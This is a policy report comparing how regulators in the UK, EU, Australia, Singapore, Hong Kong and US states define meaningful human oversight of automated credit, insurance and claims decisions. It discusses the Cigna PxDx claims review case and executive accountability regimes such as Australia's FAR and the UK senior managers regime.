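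The new law doesn't define "meaningful". The fullest definition is in draft guidance from the ICO, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. Under the draft, a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
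- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Every decision about a person should have meaningful human involvement. Spot checks aren't enough, because some customers would get a decision that nobody had checked. The involvement must also come before the firm applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data for it to process does not count.

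The ICO's draft rules out some arrangements that APRA's wording leaves open. If a bank let a model decide home loans while an analyst examined fifty a week, there would be some human involvement, but under the ICO's draft every loan outside the sample would be solely automated. The fifty sampled loans would also be solely automated if the analyst looked at them only after the bank had told the applicants its decisions. The ICO gives a similar example of a bank that raises credit card limits automatically and brings in a person only if the customer challenges the result.

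According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), British law separates human *involvement*, which happens while a firm is making a decision, from human *intervention*, a review that a customer can ask for afterwards. The person who intervenes needs much the same powers and training as someone involved in the decision, plus the original facts and any new evidence from the customer. Firms should also monitor the results of these reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

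The distinction suits fraud controls, where a bank can accept that the block is automated and offer a quick human review afterwards. The ICO regards freezing someone's account as potentially significant, so the safeguards may well apply. But the ICO's time limit is not much help in urgent cases. A firm must act without undue delay but has up to a month, and a customer whose house deposit is due that afternoon needs an answer within the hour.

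The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on the subject, which will carry more weight in enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the code will draw on evidence the regulator has been collecting about AI agents. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that set out cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful, so they could override the ICO's view of a particular practice. Firms seem to need guidance, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they have been applying the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

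### What an overseer must be able to do under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the design of the system. It has a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must supply it in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

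- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

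The first item would be difficult for a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool and learns little about how it works. If the tool performs badly for self-employed applicants because the developer had little data on them, an overseer needs to know that to watch for it. Interpretation can also go wrong in simple ways. An underwriter who sees a risk score of 80 has to know whether it means an 80% chance of a claim or a place in the riskiest fifth of applicants.

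Article 14 treats over-reliance as a design problem as well as a personal failing. A screen that shows the recommendation in green with a large "accept" button, and hides the payslips two menus away, makes the officer's job needlessly hard. However, the article requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely, which may not be enough to help them resist it.

The last two powers belong to different roles. A decision-maker can override a single output to help one applicant, while a monitor can stop the system to protect later applicants. An insurer that discovers its pricing model has processed a medical code incorrectly for a month needs the power to stop the system, since correcting one premium would leave the rest wrong.

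Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each credit score or premium. Having a well-equipped person monitor the system could satisfy it, but a lender might still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if it refuses applicants automatically without a valid exception. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own credit model for its own use has duties under both Article 14 and Article 26.

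The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* names creditworthiness assessment among them. The list also includes life and health insurance pricing. According to Cobalt, the rules were delayed because technical standards and official guidelines were not ready. The list leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, so a bank's fraud model doesn't fall under Article 14 through the list's credit-scoring entry. Until the new date, a European borrower who wants a human to consider their application has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

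### Australia's disclosure duty

The rule that starts in Australia on 10 December 2026 covers more decisions than the European and British ones but requires much less. It applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organisation's privacy policy must then describe the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds where a person decides but a program does something closely related to making the decision.

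The Australian duty almost certainly covers a language model that drafts a credit assessment and recommends refusal, even if a diligent officer checks every line. In Europe and the UK, that officer's work would take the decision outside the rules on automated decisions. The Australian duty would probably not cover a tool that only corrects the grammar of the refusal letter, because the bank has already decided.

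The duty gives applicants no right to an explanation of their own case or to a review by a person. A privacy policy describes general practice, and few people will read one before applying for a mortgage. The new rule also contains no test of meaningful involvement. A bank whose officers approve drafts without reading them might list those loans as decisions that people make with a program's help, and customers couldn't tell from the policy that the officers contribute nothing. A false description could still get the bank into trouble, for instance under laws against misleading customers, but someone would first have to discover how the officers work.

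### Information, time, competence and authority

Together, the European and British texts support treating human involvement as meaningful when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and actually considers the case.

*Information* means access to the facts behind the output. The ICO's draft requires the reviewer to take the relevant data into account. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises earlier ICO advice that went further, saying reviewers should be able to see information the system did not use. In lending, that could be an applicant's explanation by phone that they missed repayments during a hospital stay.

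*Competence* includes knowledge of both the work and the tool. An experienced credit officer may be excellent at reading payslips but not know that the model tends to output a made-up figure when a scan is blurred. A data analyst may know about that flaw but lack the experience to assess a payslip.

*Authority* depends partly on formal power, which both the ICO and the AI Act require, and partly on what happens to people who use it. If an officer can accept a draft with one click but must write a page to reject it, and rejections count against a productivity target, the officer has less authority than the job description suggests.

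Neither the ICO's list nor Article 14 mentions time per case, but their other requirements imply it, since nobody can assess a file without enough time to read it. A junior employee who has three hundred files to approve in an eight-hour day gets 96 seconds for each, without breaks. That might be enough for a small overdraft with one page of figures, but not for a mortgage with six months of bank statements. To check whether reviewers have enough time, a firm can time careful officers on a sample of files, first without the AI draft and then with it, and compare the results with the workload it sets.

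A person who lacks any one of the four can't make up for it with the others. For example, a senior doctor with complete authority still can't assess a patient's records in a second. Even all four don't guarantee a good decision, because a capable reviewer with plenty of time may still trust the machine too much.

The conditions apply differently to monitors. A monitor needs error rates and complaints more than individual payslips, and must be able to recognise unusual patterns and have the authority to stop the system. The time condition also covers how quickly information reaches the monitor, since quarterly figures can arrive three months too late.

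### The officer who sees only the draft

In the loan example, suppose the officer gets the model's three-page assessment but not the payslips and bank statements behind it. She has fifteen years' experience, half an hour for each file and full authority to refuse the loan. The assessment recommends approval and gives the applicant's regular income as $9,000 a month, although $2,000 of that was overtime in a single month.

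She can usefully check that the repayments fit the stated income, that the loan meets the bank's policy and that the draft is consistent, but the false figure will pass all those checks. Because the model has found the facts and she can only judge what follows from them, she is approving the most important point in this case without being able to verify it. More time or more training in credit would not help her.

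A bank might object that credit committees have always approved large loans on the basis of memos, and that directors rarely ask to see a payslip. If those committees are making decisions, the bank could argue, so is an employee who relies on AI output.

The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out the analyst who writes the memo in a traditional bank. The analyst has read the documents, knows which figures looked odd and can answer the committee's questions. When a model writes the memo, it is possible that nobody has looked at the payslips. The bank could solve this without making the officer read everything. For example, another employee could verify the main figures, or the draft could link each figure to the page it came from. With links, the officer could open the payslips and see the overtime, but only if she has time to follow them. She would also still need a way to notice facts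 that the model had left out.

If the bank changes nothing, the legal result depends on where it operates. In the EU, a refusal that the officer signs without considering the relevant data could be challenged as a solely automated decision. The bank would then need an exception, such as the applicant's consent. A British bank could continue if it provided the required safeguards, though it should check whether the bank statements revealed sensitive matters, such as payments to a clinic. An Australian bank would have to mention the practice in its privacy policy. If APRA considers home loans high-risk, it might also not accept a signature as human involvement.

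### Cigna's claims reviews

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong into PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and set the claim aside for denial if the pair was not on Cigna's list of acceptable matches. A company doctor then signed off on the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

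Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each request would have taken 25,000 hours, the working time of nearly eighty doctors for those two months.

Cigna's doctors had medical qualifications and the formal power to approve a claim, but they lacked time, and according to the investigation they did not open the patients' files. Competence and authority are the easiest conditions for a firm to document, since it can produce a licence and a job description. The investigation also described a patient, himself a doctor, whose claim for a vitamin D test Cigna denied. An outside reviewer eventually found that the test had been medically necessary. This reversal is weak evidence of how often PxDx was wrong, because it is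 a single case and people who appeal are not typical, but it shows what someone who looked at the case could find.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine tests, that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, and that the tool was simple sorting technology rather than AI. The last point seems fair, since PxDx was much cruder than a language model. The case is therefore evidence about human review rather than about generative AI. A more sophisticated tool could make that review easier to skip by giving a convincing medical reason with each denial.

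Cigna could also have argued that its doctors made the decision when they drew up the list of matches, and that PxDx only applied it. Similarly, under the ICO's draft, a system may not be making a decision of its own if it only applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's rule to accept only certain payment cards. Medical necessity is harder to reduce to such a rule because it can depend on the patient's history, which a pair of codes leaves out. It is also unclear why Cigna needed a doctor to sign if the list had already determined the outcome.

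Customers sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing, among other things, that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but allowed claims based on that promise to continue. The judge was deciding whether the customers had a case to argue, and did not determine how the doctors had worked or whether Cigna had broken the law.

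## Which decisions need a person

Careful human review is expensive, as the Cigna figures showed, so supervisors reserve human involvement for decisions where it seems worth the cost. APRA reserves it for "high-risk decisions" but doesn't define the term. Authorities elsewhere have been more specific. Singapore has each firm rate its own uses of AI, while the EU lists high-risk uses in a law. Hong Kong's banking regulator was initially cautious about all customer-facing generative AI, and several American states forbid health insurers to let software refuse treatment.

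### How Singapore sorts uses of AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 13 November 2025, consulted on them until the end of January, and issued the final text on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. Like APRA's letter, they set out supervisory expectations, not binding rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells, analysing the draft in *From principles to practice*, nevertheless expects MAS to look at AI governance in its routine inspections.

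Under the draft, a firm first finds out where it uses AI and records each use in an inventory. It then assesses the "risk materiality" of each use on three factors:

- **Impact:** what a failure could do to the firm, its customers and others.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the technology, its application and its data are.
- **Reliance:** how much autonomy the system has, and how far people oversee the process it supports.

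In its announcement of the draft, reposted by Mondo Visione, MAS said firms should apply each control where relevant and in proportion to the rating. The controls included human oversight, testing and monitoring. A firm that had not made AI an integrated part of its business would need only basic policies.

How a firm combines the three factors can matter a lot. Suppose a bank scores each factor from 1 to 3 and takes the average. A simple scorecard that automatically refuses mortgages might get 3 for impact, 1 for complexity and 3 for reliance. A chatbot that tells customers when branches open might get 1, 3 and 3. Both average 2.3, although a wrongly refused mortgage could lose a family a house, while wrong opening hours might waste a customer's bus fare. Multiplying the scores also gives a tie. The bank would do better to let impact set a minimum rating and use the other factors to raise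 it.

The factors also call for different remedies. High impact is the best reason to have a person decide each case. High complexity is a reason for more testing and better-trained reviewers, since an ordinary reviewer may not recognise the system's mistakes. If reliance is high, the firm needs another way to do the work and someone who can stop the system.

Reliance creates a further difficulty because human oversight affects the rating, which in turn determines the controls, including human oversight itself. The credit officer who sees a model's draft but not the payslips signs every decision, so a bank might rate its reliance on the model as moderate and conclude that light controls are enough. But the bank relies on the model completely for the applicant's income. Her token check would have lowered the rating and made the bank less likely to discover that the check was inadequate.

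The draft contained a partial remedy. Firms would assess both inherent risk, before any controls, and residual risk, after them, according to *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), an article by the legal technology company Lexplosion Solutions. A bank could first rate the drafting tool as if nobody checked its output, then lower the rating only if it had evidence that officers catch mistakes. The department that wants to use the tool should not set the final rating, because a lower one saves it money. The risk function, in the second line of defence, could check the ratings.

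### What the draft expected of human overseers

Under the draft, human oversight would continue throughout a system's life. According to Hogan Lovells, firms would give the staff who monitor AI the necessary capabilities and authority, and design systems to make monitoring easier. Lexplosion Solutions adds that firms would have to account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and document human interventions.

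This is close to the EU's Article 14 and mainly describes a monitor. Neither summary mentions a rating above which a person must make the decision. A Singaporean bank that gave its home loan model the highest rating could still argue that daily testing and a capable monitor were proportionate. MAS might disagree, but the dispute would be about the quality of the bank's controls as a whole, and the lack of a human decision-maker would not settle it.

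### What changed in the final text

The clearest change is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, as the law firm Linklaters noted at the time. The final text has two stages (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on life cycle controls and capability.

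In its draft, MAS treated human oversight as a life cycle control. If MAS has kept it there, firms must rate their uses of AI by October 2027 but have up to another year to put the matching human oversight in place. This order makes sense because firms need the ratings to choose their controls, but a bank could rate a tool as highly risky and keep using it for months without the matching oversight. MAS could still object under its other expectations, such as those on outsourcing, which already cover AI from suppliers.

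The emphasis has also shifted slightly towards third-party AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the four main expectations in MAS's announcement: oversight with clear accountabilities, risk management across the AI life cycle, management of risks from third-party AI, and proportionate application. In the draft, third-party AI was one of the life cycle controls. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) made it the headline. The draft already held firms responsible for AI they bought, so the change may be more in presentation than in substance.

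"Oversight" in that announcement means oversight by the board and senior management, whom this report calls accountable people. The announcement doesn't commit MAS to requiring a person to decide any particular loan or claim.

MAS reported that respondents to its consultation strongly supported its proportionate approach. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, backed the proposal's aims. Firms have an obvious reason to like a method under which they do the rating. There is also a good argument for it, since a supervisor's own list could quickly go out of date. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, said the regulator's principles-based approach is meant to help firms apply risk management proportionately as AI evolves.

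The final Guidelines cover agents but leave much of the detail for later. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful, and has published a white paper with the industry on checking an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. In the meantime, the reliance factor should raise agents' ratings, because a firm gives an agent more autonomy than it gives a drafting tool. Some people want firmer limits. In November, Tan (2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*) reported that Menon saw no reason to give an agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. In the same report, a minister called for guardrails in proportion to risk, which is closer to what MAS has done.

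### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act removes most of firms' discretion over which decisions need a person. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* called Singapore's draft generally less prescriptive than the Act. Annex III lists the Act's high-risk uses, and two entries matter most to banks and insurers. One covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except systems for detecting financial fraud. The other covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Listed systems must meet the Act's human oversight requirements, which from December 2027 will include letting a person override or stop the system.

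A list is easier to apply than a rating. A bank that scores mortgage applicants can't use a simple model or experienced staff as a reason to rate the risk as low. But a fixed list also leaves gaps, and this one omits claims handling and all home and motor insurance. It covers the pricing of life insurance but not an insurer's wrongful refusal to pay for a burnt-down house, even though the refusal harms a family far more than a slightly high life insurance premium. The credit entry covers people and not companies, so a model that assesses a loan to a small incorporated business may fall outside it even if the owner's livelihood depends on the money. The European Commission can add uses that are as risky as those already listed, but until it does, a firm can treat them as outside these rules.

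The Act also exempts systems in a listed area that don't materially influence a decision. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a person's assessment, for instance by sorting uploaded files into payslips and bank statements. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends refusing the loan is profiling the applicant, because it evaluates their finances, so the bank can't claim the exemption by calling the recommendation preparatory.

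### Hong Kong's early caution

In a circular of 19 August 2024 on consumer protection and generative AI, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a "human in the loop" during the early stage of using generative AI with customers. It meant that a person should retain control of the decision-making process, to make sure the model's output was accurate and not misleading. Banks should also, as far as practicable, let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene. Where a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to have a decision reviewed.

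Here, whether a person is needed depends on the technology and on who receives the output, and the bank doesn't first have to show that a particular decision is dangerous. This was reasonable when nobody knew much about how the technology failed, because a bank can't easily rate the impact of a chatbot's mistakes before it has seen any.

Human approval is harder to apply to a live conversation. If an employee must approve every answer, the chatbot offers little advantage over having customers talk to the employee directly. ASIC found Australian firms using a compromise, in which staff had vetted the chatbot's possible answers beforehand. That keeps people in control of the content, but it gives up most of what generative AI adds. The HKMA also set no date or error rate at which the early stage ends. A bank that launched a chatbot in 2024 could claim that two years of good results are enough,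 and its supervisor would find little in the circular to measure that claim against.

In November 2024, Hong Kong's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, singled out investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk uses of language models. For these uses, it expected a person to check each output for factual accuracy before it reached the user, so checking samples afterwards would not be enough.

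### American bans on automated denials

California went furthest on health insurers' decisions about whether treatment is medically necessary. Its law SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make the determination, after considering the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

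The law requires a person to make the decision and specifies what that person must consider. It covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing, as Cigna did about PxDx, that its tool was only simple sorting technology. The law sets no minimum review time, but a doctor who never opened the file would struggle to show that they had considered the patient's history.

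Other states set different limits. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", but it allows them for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial personally and exercise independent judgement. Nebraska's law forbids an insurer to use AI as the *sole* basis for a denial. An insurer might comply by adding a doctor who almost always agrees with the AI, which is the same problem the Europeans had with "solely".

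These laws don't cover home or motor claims, and state insurance law largely doesn't reach health plans that American employers fund themselves. The laws also don't guarantee that the doctor's judgement is better than the software's. Their advantage is that an insurer can't use a low error rate or a favourable risk rating as a reason to leave the doctor out.

### The three examples compared

The table applies each method to the fraud model, the home loan and the storm claim as if the firm operated where that method applies. The Singapore results are estimates because each firm would do its own rating.

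| Method | Blocked card payment | Home loan drafted by a model | Storm claim handled by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: the firm rates each use | High reliance, usually modest impact; a monitor is probably enough | High impact; the firm must justify the oversight it chooses | Depends on the payment limit and on what happens to claims marked suspicious |
| EU: list in the AI Act | Not listed as credit scoring, because of the fraud exception | Listed; overseers must be able to override and stop the system | Not listed |
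| Hong Kong: HKMA's 2024 circular | Not covered if the model is predictive | Probably not covered if only staff see the draft | Not covered, as the HKMA supervises banks; a similar bank tool would need human control at first |
| California: ban on automated denials | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered; in health insurance, the agent could approve care but not deny, delay or reduce it |

None of the methods would have a person review each card payment, which fits what APRA said about fraud in 2024. They differ most on the home loan. The EU singles it out, while the HKMA's circular probably doesn't cover it because an employee, rather than the applicant, reads the model's output. If the bank used a chatbot to explain a refusal to the applicant, the circular would apply to the explanation, and the bank would have to keep a person in control of the chatbot's wording. The circular has no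 equivalent instruction for the draft that led to the refusal. The HKMA's broader 2019 principles on AI would still make the bank's board and senior management accountable for the loan decision.

The storm claim gets the least attention. Only Singapore's method covers it directly, and under that method the insurer rates itself. The GDPR might give a European policyholder some protection if the insurer refused a claim automatically, but the agent in the example doesn't refuse claims. It refers suspicious ones to an assessor.

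An Australian firm that has to interpret "high-risk" could combine these methods. It could keep a short list of decisions that always count as high-risk, such as refusing a home loan or a large claim, so that no department can lower their rating to save money. It could rate everything else as MAS suggests, and treat new customer-facing tools cautiously until it has results from its own customers. APRA's letter doesn't require this, but it would help the firm explain to a supervisor how it decides which decisions need a person.

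### Small errors and influential summaries

Sorting by risk works badly when no single decision looks important. Suppose the storm agent misreads a clause and deducts $200 too much from each of 30,000 simple claims. Few policyholders would lose enough to complain, and many wouldn't notice, but together they would lose $6 million. A firm that judges risk one decision at a time, which is the natural reading of APRA's phrase, would class each claim as low-risk. MAS's method does better because the firm rates the use of AI rather than each decision, so it can count the full $6 million as possible impact.

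As with the drafting tool that overstates incomes, a monitor who sees totals is more likely to find this error than assessors who read one claim at a time. The insurer could also set an escalation threshold that stops the agent if a week's deductions under any one clause reach twice their usual level. Random samples help too if they are large enough. If a fault affects one claim in fifty, a sample of 50 claims has only about a 64% chance of including an affected claim, while a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. The person reading the sample still has to recognise the mistake.

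A summary can largely determine a decision, even when a person makes it. Suppose an assessor must decide whether a storm or years of wear caused a roof to leak. A language model condenses the engineer's forty-page report to half a page and leaves out a sentence saying that the tiles were sound a month before the storm. The assessor reads the summary and refuses the claim. The insurer's inventory might still describe the tool as "summarises documents" and give it a low rating.

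California's law deals with this fairly well in its own field, because the doctor has to consider the patient's history and can't rely only on a summary that omits the important part. Under the EU's list, a provider might argue that a summary only prepares for a person's assessment, and the argument could succeed if the tool doesn't profile anyone. A firm applying MAS's reliance factor can catch the problem if it asks how much the assessor depends on the summary, and not just who signs.

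An insurer can test whether the summaries influence decisions by giving the same fifty old claims to two groups of assessors, one with the summaries and one with the full reports, and comparing their decisions. If the groups often disagree, the tool is influencing decisions and should get the same rating as those decisions. The disagreement wouldn't show which group was right, since a good summary can draw attention to something a tired reader would miss. A senior assessor would need to look closely at the claims on which the groups differed.

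### Approvals, refusals and delays

The American laws treat refusals more strictly than approvals. This is easy to defend in health insurance, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Requiring a doctor for every denial but not for approvals also gives insurers a reason to approve doubtful requests. Critics could fairly say that this raises premiums. Supporters would reply that patients should not be the ones who suffer when a request is doubtful.

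The argument for reviewing only refusals is much weaker in lending, where a wrong approval can leave a borrower with a debt they can't repay and the bank with a bad loan. If a bank let its model approve home loans and sent only the proposed refusals to an officer, it would protect applicants from wrongful rejection, but nobody would check the approved loans. The officers would also get a misleading picture of the model, because they would see its wrongful refusals but not its wrongful approvals. Wrongful approvals would probably worry a prudential supervisor more, especially if many of them occur while house prices are falling. A bank that can't fully review both groups could send officers all the refusals, along with the largest and least certain approvals.

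Many outcomes fall between full approval and refusal. An insurer may pay $8,000 on a $12,000 claim, or a bank may offer a smaller loan at a higher rate. California's health care rule covers the equivalent by including decisions to modify treatment. A firm that requires a person only for "refusals" should decide whether partial refusals count, because the system may produce more of them than staff expect.

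Human involvement can do harm by causing delay. Suppose a large storm leads the agent to mark 5,000 claims as suspicious, and the insurer has twenty assessors who can each investigate ten a day. The last policyholder would wait 25 working days, or five weeks, for an assessor to look at the claim. If most of the marked claims are honest, a policy meant to protect policyholders may leave several thousand of them living with damaged roofs while they wait.

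California bans letting software delay care, since waiting can be as bad as refusal, but it is less clear how the ban applies when software refers a request to a doctor who takes several days to reach it. An insurer that uses people for high-risk decisions therefore needs a time limit for their reviews and a plan for finding more reviewers after a disaster. It could also split the decision, so that the agent immediately pays for a tarpaulin and a week's accommodation on every plausibly covered claim, including suspicious ones, and an assessor decides the rest of the claim. Some of those payments would go to fraudsters, but the insurer could cap that loss in advance.

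## Who answers: named executives and boards

When an insurer lets an AI agent pay small storm claims without a person deciding them, someone still has to answer for those decisions. In Australia, the main law that makes individuals responsible is the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR). It began for banks on 15 March 2024 and for insurers and pension trustees on 15 March 2025, according to APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime (FAR)*. It replaced a regime that had covered only banks since 2018, after a royal commission into financial misconduct recommended extending those rules to every firm APRA regulates.

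### The people the law holds accountable

Under the *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023*, an accountable person is someone whose position gives them "actual or effective senior executive responsibility" for the firm or a significant part of its operations. Rules made by the minister add particular responsibilities and positions. The legal term is narrower than the everyday meaning of "accountable". A bank's inventory might name a product manager as the owner of its loan-drafting tool, but the manager is probably too junior to be an accountable person under the Act, so the executive above them would have to answer instead.

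The firm must ensure that its accountable persons' responsibilities cover every part of its operations. Every AI system it uses should therefore fall within some executive's area, even if nobody has "AI" in their job title.

APRA and ASIC don't set how many accountable persons a firm should have. Their consultation draft, *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), warns that registering many junior people may dilute accountability, and that naming a few executives who don't really run everything may concentrate it too much. A bank would risk concentrating it too much if it made a new "head of AI" answer for every model while other executives decided how to use the models.

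APRA and ASIC also don't vet these people before they start. The firm declares that the person is suitable, and if the application is complete, registration follows automatically after 21 days. So neither regulator checks in advance whether an executive who will answer for an AI system understands it.

### Duties and reasonable steps

In carrying out their responsibilities, an accountable person must:

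- act with honesty, integrity, skill, care and diligence
- deal with the regulators openly and cooperatively
- take reasonable steps to prevent matters that would harm the firm's prudential standing or reputation
- take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from materially breaching certain laws.

Those laws include the banking, insurance, consumer credit and financial services Acts, and instruments made under them. This covers APRA's binding standards, such as CPS 230, but not its April letter on AI. The Privacy Act and the discrimination laws aren't included. An executive whose chatbot leaked customers' records might still have breached a duty, but a regulator would have to establish the breach on other grounds, such as damage to the bank's prudential reputation.

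The last two duties cover harm to the firm and serious breaches by it. One wrongly refused mortgage would rarely trigger them, but the same error in thousands of files might.

These duties require executives to take reasonable steps, so an executive doesn't automatically breach them when something goes wrong. Under the Act, reasonable steps include having appropriate governance, controls and risk management; having safeguards against inappropriate delegation; having procedures for finding and fixing problems; and taking appropriate action when someone breaks or may have broken the rules. The list is not exhaustive and doesn't specify how much of each is enough.

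When two executives share a responsibility, each has the full duty. This stops co-heads from blaming each other, but it doesn't help much when executives have different responsibilities and a failure falls in the gap between them.

### Statements, maps and pay

Larger firms must give the regulators an accountability statement for each accountable person, setting out that person's responsibilities. The person signs it to confirm that it is accurate and that they understand their duties. The firm must also supply an accountability map, which names all accountable persons and shows who reports to whom. The threshold is $20 billion in total assets for a bank, $10 billion for a general or life insurer and $3 billion for a health insurer. A smaller bank has the same duties but needn't file these documents, so after a failure it may be harder to establish who was responsible for what.

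The draft guidance treats a change from "ensure" to "oversight" in an executive's statement as one the firm would probably have to report, because it alters what the executive answers for. An executive who must *ensure* that loan assessments are accurate takes on more responsibility than an executive who has *oversight* of the team that produces them.

The firm must defer at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay, such as bonuses, for at least four years. If a head of lending is due a $500,000 bonus for 2027, on targets set before the year began, the bank must hold back $200,000 until the end of 2030. The four years run from the start of the performance period, so only three of them follow the bonus year. A loan that looked safer than it was because of an AI draft could easily take longer than that to go bad. Executives are exempt from deferral if the deferred amount would be under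 $50,000, which means a bonus below $125,000.

If the executive breaches a duty, the firm must cut their variable pay in proportion to the breach, to zero if necessary, and report the cut to the regulators within 30 days. The firm can take the money from a different year's bonus. If it suspects a breach when the deferral period ends, it must keep holding the money until it has decided whether one occurred.

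The executive's employer therefore makes the first judgement, and it has mixed motives. The firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that its executives meet their duties, but finding that the head of lending failed could raise questions about the board's oversight.

APRA and ASIC can disqualify an executive who has breached a duty. They don't need a court order, but both regulators generally have to agree. They can also ask a court to fine the firm. The Act enforces an executive's own duties through pay cuts and disqualification, although a court can also fine someone for taking part in the firm's breach.

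### The British regime

The FAR is modelled on Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, as Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA and ASIC announce welcome reforms to the Financial Accountability Regime* (2026) points out. The British regime started for banks in March 2016 and for insurers in December 2018. Its two regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), generally have to approve senior managers before they start the job.

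In the UK, senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with the rules. *FAR Lessons from UK Enforcement* (2025), by the Australian pension industry body ASFA, compares these duties with the Australian ones. The British text is more explicit about delegation. It requires a senior manager who delegates to choose an appropriate person and oversee the delegation effectively, while the Australian Act mentions only safeguards against inappropriate delegation.

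Britain also has a "duty of responsibility". A regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove all three. Parliament had planned to make senior managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea.

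British regulators can fine a senior manager directly for breaching these duties, so the penalty doesn't depend on the employer cutting a bonus. The British regime also covers more junior staff than Australia's FAR, which applies only to directors and senior executives. Britain's basic conduct rules apply to most staff, including the credit officer who signs the loan, and firms must certify each year that people in certain influential jobs below senior manager level are fit to do them.

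### Where AI fits in

Neither regime lists AI as a separate responsibility. Australia's final rules prescribe 12 responsibilities, according to Bright Law's *Financial Accountability Regime Minister Rules registered* (2024). An earlier version, quoted in Bright Law's *Financial Accountability Regime Minister Rules 2022*, listed senior responsibility for the firm's business activities, its overall risk controls, and its information management, including IT systems. A bank could plausibly put a loan-drafting tool under any of these three.

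APRA hasn't said which of them is right, and it didn't specify in its April letter which executive should own an AI system. In *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management*, Rockman, McQuillen and colleagues (2026) read the letter as requiring every accountable person to understand how AI is used in their area and what risks it brings. That is a law firm's reading, but it fits the rule that executives' responsibilities must together cover the whole business.

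Firms must currently record in the FAR register who is responsible for each key function on a prescribed list. APRA and ASIC (2026) propose to stop prescribing these functions. The change, due to start in early 2027, is meant to cut paperwork, but it would also remove a list to which the regulators could have added AI. Executives' duties would stay the same, and a firm could still keep its own record of who answers for each AI system.

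The FCA has been clearer, saying in 2024 that any use of AI in a business area falls within the responsibilities of the senior manager for that area. When the British regulators asked the industry about AI, most respondents thought the existing structures were adequate. But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA explain what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers.

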